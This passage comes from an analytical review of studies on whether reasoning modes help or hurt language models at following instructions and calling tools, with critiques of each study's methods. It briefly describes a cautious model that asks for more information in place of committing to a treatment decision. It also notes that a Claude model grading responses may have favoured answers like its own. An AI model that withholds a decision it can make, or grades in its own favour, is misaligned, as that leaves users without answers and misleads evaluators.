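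Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar pattern. With thinking, its gap fell from 10.00 to 3.87 where tools were necessary but rose from 8.55 to 33.67 where they were not. An unnecessary call is a mild mistake, though, since an agent with a translation tool may have good reason to use it.

Other reasoning models had large gaps even when they needed tools. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 44.51, slightly larger than Qwen3-235B-Instruct's, although the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was only 2.58. GPT-5 had the largest gap in the study, 72.55 on the mixed tasks. It judged about 82% of them correctly but called the right tools for only 9%. Better judgement can therefore contribute to a larger gap.

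### Lower compliance after reasoning

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning usually made models worse at following instructions. The researchers tested models on IFEval and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions that combine several constraints, some of which depend on one another. Each model answered once directly and once after being prompted to think step by step about the constraints.

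On IFEval, all but one of the models did worse with reasoning. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%. The average loss across the 13 models with detailed results was 5.6 points. Models with built-in reasoning lost less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode also scored 90.2%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Much of the harm may therefore come from asking a model to reason in a way it wasn't trained to.

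The researchers read through the cases in which reasoning changed the result and found that it sometimes helped a model override a habit. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to end a cover letter with an exact phrase and a phone number. Without reasoning, it broke the rule by adding a full stop. With reasoning, it wrote that nothing could follow the number and left the full stop out.

Both published examples of reasoning making Claude worse at following instructions are open to dispute. In one, Claude wrote an Italian haiku without commas, as instructed, but was marked as failing because its reasoning contained commas. The study's stated method was to judge only the answer, so this looks like a scoring error. In the other, Claude had to avoid commas and repeat "the exact entire request above" before writing an advertisement. With reasoning, it copied one more sentence of the request, which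 contained a comma, so it arguably followed the instruction to repeat the request better than it did without reasoning. Two examples can't show how common such cases were, but they make the size of the average loss less certain.

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, which has 420 maths problems with one to three added constraints, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in only 50.71% of its responses.

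They found that few responses from the weaker models both solved the problem and met the constraints, and took this as a sign that models sacrifice one aim for the other. But two separate skills would produce the same pattern. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints on 28%, so with independent errors it would do both only

0.32 × 0.28 ≈ 9%

of the time. A better sign of interference is that most models solved fewer problems once the constraints were there. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 52.86% to 31.67%, though Qwen3-32B fell only from 72.62% to 70.00%.

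Training a model to reason also tended to lower compliance. After training on long worked solutions, Qwen2.5-7B met all the constraints 7.86% of the time, down from 15.95%, while its average maths score rose from 13.59 to 23.10. Reinforcement learning on maths lowered compliance less, to 10.48%, or to 14.52% with a small reward for marking the reasoning as separate from the answer. These models followed few of the instructions before the training, so the results may not apply to models that already follow instructions well.

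### Distance and attention

In MathIF, responses with longer reasoning met fewer constraints. This is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes models to miss constraints, because hard problems tend to need longer reasoning and models also met fewer constraints on hard problems. Fu and colleagues therefore made a small model reason for longer about the same problems by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The share of constraints it met fell steadily as they added the word more times.

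When reinforcement learning limited responses to 1,000 tokens, the small model met all the constraints 19.05% of the time and averaged 28.73% on maths. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it met them less often (14.29%) but scored higher on maths (39.82%).

One possible reason is that the model's attention mechanism gives less weight to the instruction. *When Thinking Fails* measures this as

constraint attention = total weight on the constraint's tokens ÷ number of those tokens

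averaged across the model's layers and attention heads. While models wrote their answers, this value was usually lower if they had reasoned first. The drop was larger in cases where reasoning hurt compliance than in cases where it helped.

Some drop in attention to the instruction is inevitable, because the weights on all the visible tokens add up to one. If a model spread its attention evenly over 100 tokens, each would get 1%. After 400 tokens of reasoning, each would get 0.2%, even if the model treated the instruction no differently from other tokens. The larger drop in failed cases is more informative, but the published measurements come from two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. If distance were the main problem, longer reasoning should also have done more harm, but the study found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance (−0.18 to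 0.15).

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) examines how a prompt's influence fades as a model writes. According to the paper, attention weights alone are a misleading measure of that influence, but its experiments support part of the explanation. Increasing a model's attention to the prompt made it follow instructions more often, although it also began to repeat the instructions.

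Distance should matter most for instructions that a model has to carry out at the end of its response. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this by adding tasks to prompts that contained a formatting instruction. Adding five maths problems reduced compliance from 86–89% to 67–72% in three models, including the reasoning model o4-mini. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek-V3.1 did 50 points worse at ending with a required phrase but only 11 points worse at avoiding commas. The other two models lost 17 points on the ending and none on commas.

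Mittal suggests that models still follow a ban on commas because it applies to every token, whereas they have to retain an instruction about a closing phrase until the end. However, each type of instruction had only six prompts. The closing-phrase prompts also asked for the phrase as part of the first task, before adding "Additionally, please also complete the following". A model that put the phrase at the end of the first task and then did the maths may therefore have followed the prompt correctly.

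### Reminders, reflection and selective reasoning

If distance is the problem, repeating the instruction after the reasoning should help. Fu and colleagues inserted the constraints again just before the final answer. Qwen3-32B then met all of them 59.29% of the time, up from 43.81%, but the share of maths problems it solved fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The drop was much larger for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a smaller model, which went from 51.90% to 30.00%. Maths accuracy may have fallen because the reminder interrupted the reasoning with another "Wait".

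In Mittal's tests, a prominent instruction at the start and a reminder at the end raised compliance to between 90 and 100%. But these prompts also dropped the original writing task and kept only its formatting instruction. The models therefore had less to do, which probably explains why they often did better than on the original prompts with no extra task.

*When Thinking Fails* compares four other remedies. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered IFEval scores for most of the open models, with Llama-3.1-70B's falling from 77.3% to 44.5%. Asking a model to check and revise its answer worked better, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score from 57.7% to 74.3%, above its 63.6% without reasoning. But self-checking lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench, perhaps because the models were poor at judging more complicated answers.

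The other two remedies use reasoning only for some instructions. When the models decided for themselves, they often chose to reason when it didn't help. A separate classifier, trained for each model on half of the test data, did better. It raised Llama-3-8B from 59.0% to 69.7%, for example, but that is still below the 75.2% the model scored without reasoning. On IFEval, the classifier beat answering directly for only 3 of the 13 models, so for the others it would have been at least as good never to reason. (The comparison is approximate, because the classifier's scores come from the other half of the data.)

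### Naming the right treatment step without choosing it

A model can name the right answer in its reasoning and still not give it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care, drawn from treatment guidelines and published cases. In 3.1 to 9.1% of the items, depending on the model, the model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but its final decision was not fully correct. The researchers call this the knowledge-to-action gap.

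Qwen 3.6-Plus had the largest gap and Gemini 3.1 Pro the smallest. Gemini committed to a course of action far more often than most of the other models, and got only 15.8% of the guideline decisions right, the lowest score of the nine. Its small gap did not mean it was better at applying its knowledge. A cautious model could have a large gap because it would typically list the right treatment among several acceptable ones, then ask for more information instead of choosing.

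Mentioning a treatment in a list is weak evidence of knowing that it is the right one. A program identified these cases. Oncologists agreed with 93% of its verdicts on the models' decisions, but that check did not cover whether the reasoning endorsed the correct step. The models also had to fill in a form that listed the decision before the reasoning. If they filled in the fields in that order, the "reasoning" explained a decision they had already made. The study did not compare models with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning widens or narrows the gap.

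### Rules for business chatbots

In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking, using 600 customer questions and five sets of rules for support chatbots. The rules included tone, length and which topics to decline. The model broke them 1,202 times without thinking and 1,094 times with it, a reduction of 9%.

Thinking models did not consistently do better than the others in the researchers' own counts, although the researchers conclude that they did. GPT-5 did best, with 660 violations. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking had 731, fewer than the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro (756), o4-mini (812) and DeepSeek-R1 (1,061). These models differ in much more than whether they reason, so only the two Gemini 2.5 Flash results isolate the effect of thinking.

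The scoring is also a weakness, because Claude Sonnet 4 counted the violations, including its own, and may have favoured responses like those it would write. Some rules also conflicted. One chatbot had to decline irrelevant questions with "Sorry, I can't help you with that", while a general instruction to every chatbot required a different sentence. The researchers work at Yellow.ai, which builds such chatbots for businesses, and took the questions from its internal benchmark. The test is therefore realistic but hard for others to check.

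### Which instructions benefit from reasoning

The conflicting results make more sense if reasoning helps with some instructions and hurts with others. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compared the same models with thinking on and off and removed the reasoning before scoring, which avoids two of the problems in the earlier studies. On IFEval, thinking lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.55 to 3.52 points. It raised the scores of three of four Hunyuan models from Tencent by 1.48 to 3.33 points and did not change the score of the other.

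These small averages are the net of larger gains and losses. For Qwen3-14B, thinking turned 4.8% of the prompts from failures into successes and 5.4% from successes into failures. Some of these changes would probably occur after any small rewording of the prompt, but they also vary with the type of instruction. Qwen3 models gained 5.3 points on instructions that require planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of the response. They lost 8.5 points on instructions that require an exact form, where a single stray word or punctuation mark means failure.

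Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern in those models is partly a result of the sorting. The Hunyuan models, which provide an independent test, gained 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning and lost 5.3 to 9.6 on exact form.

Thinking also changed the length of the final answers, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a stray comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss on exact form was only about 2 points. That comparison leaves out at least 42% of the pairs, including those where thinking changed the length most, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the loss comes from length.

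Forgetting the rule doesn't seem to explain the failures on planning. The relevance of the reasoning to the rule had almost no correlation with whether the answer followed it (about 0.02). On average, the reasoning was most relevant when the model failed with thinking but succeeded without it. In these cases, the model may discuss the instruction and still fail to carry it out.

This division explains several of the other results. Giving exactly five wrong answers out of ten requires planning, and thinking models did much better at it in *Inverse IFEval*. Many of the constraints in IFEval and MathIF require an exact form, where reasoning can do more harm. The division is only a tendency, though, since the phone number at the end of Claude's cover letter also required an exact form.

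It also matters whether the instruction covers the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the reasoning, such as its language or length, and even the best open model followed them less than 25% of the time. A model told to write in Italian without commas may reason in English with commas and still give a perfect answer, so a test that scores both the reasoning and the answer will count far more failures than one that scores only the answer.

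Reasoning should help a model reverse "Canberra" if it has trouble recalling the name and reversing it at the same time, but a model that can already do both has little to gain. *SyntaxBench* (October 2026) found this on tasks that involve individual characters. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without thinking on four tasks that were already easy for it. Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when the prompt included one worked example, and thinking made it worse at recognising palindromes. *SyntaxBench* suggests that reasoning introduced variations in format, which outweighed its benefit on tasks with few errors left to fix. Both are mid-sized open models, so the strongest current models may behave differently.
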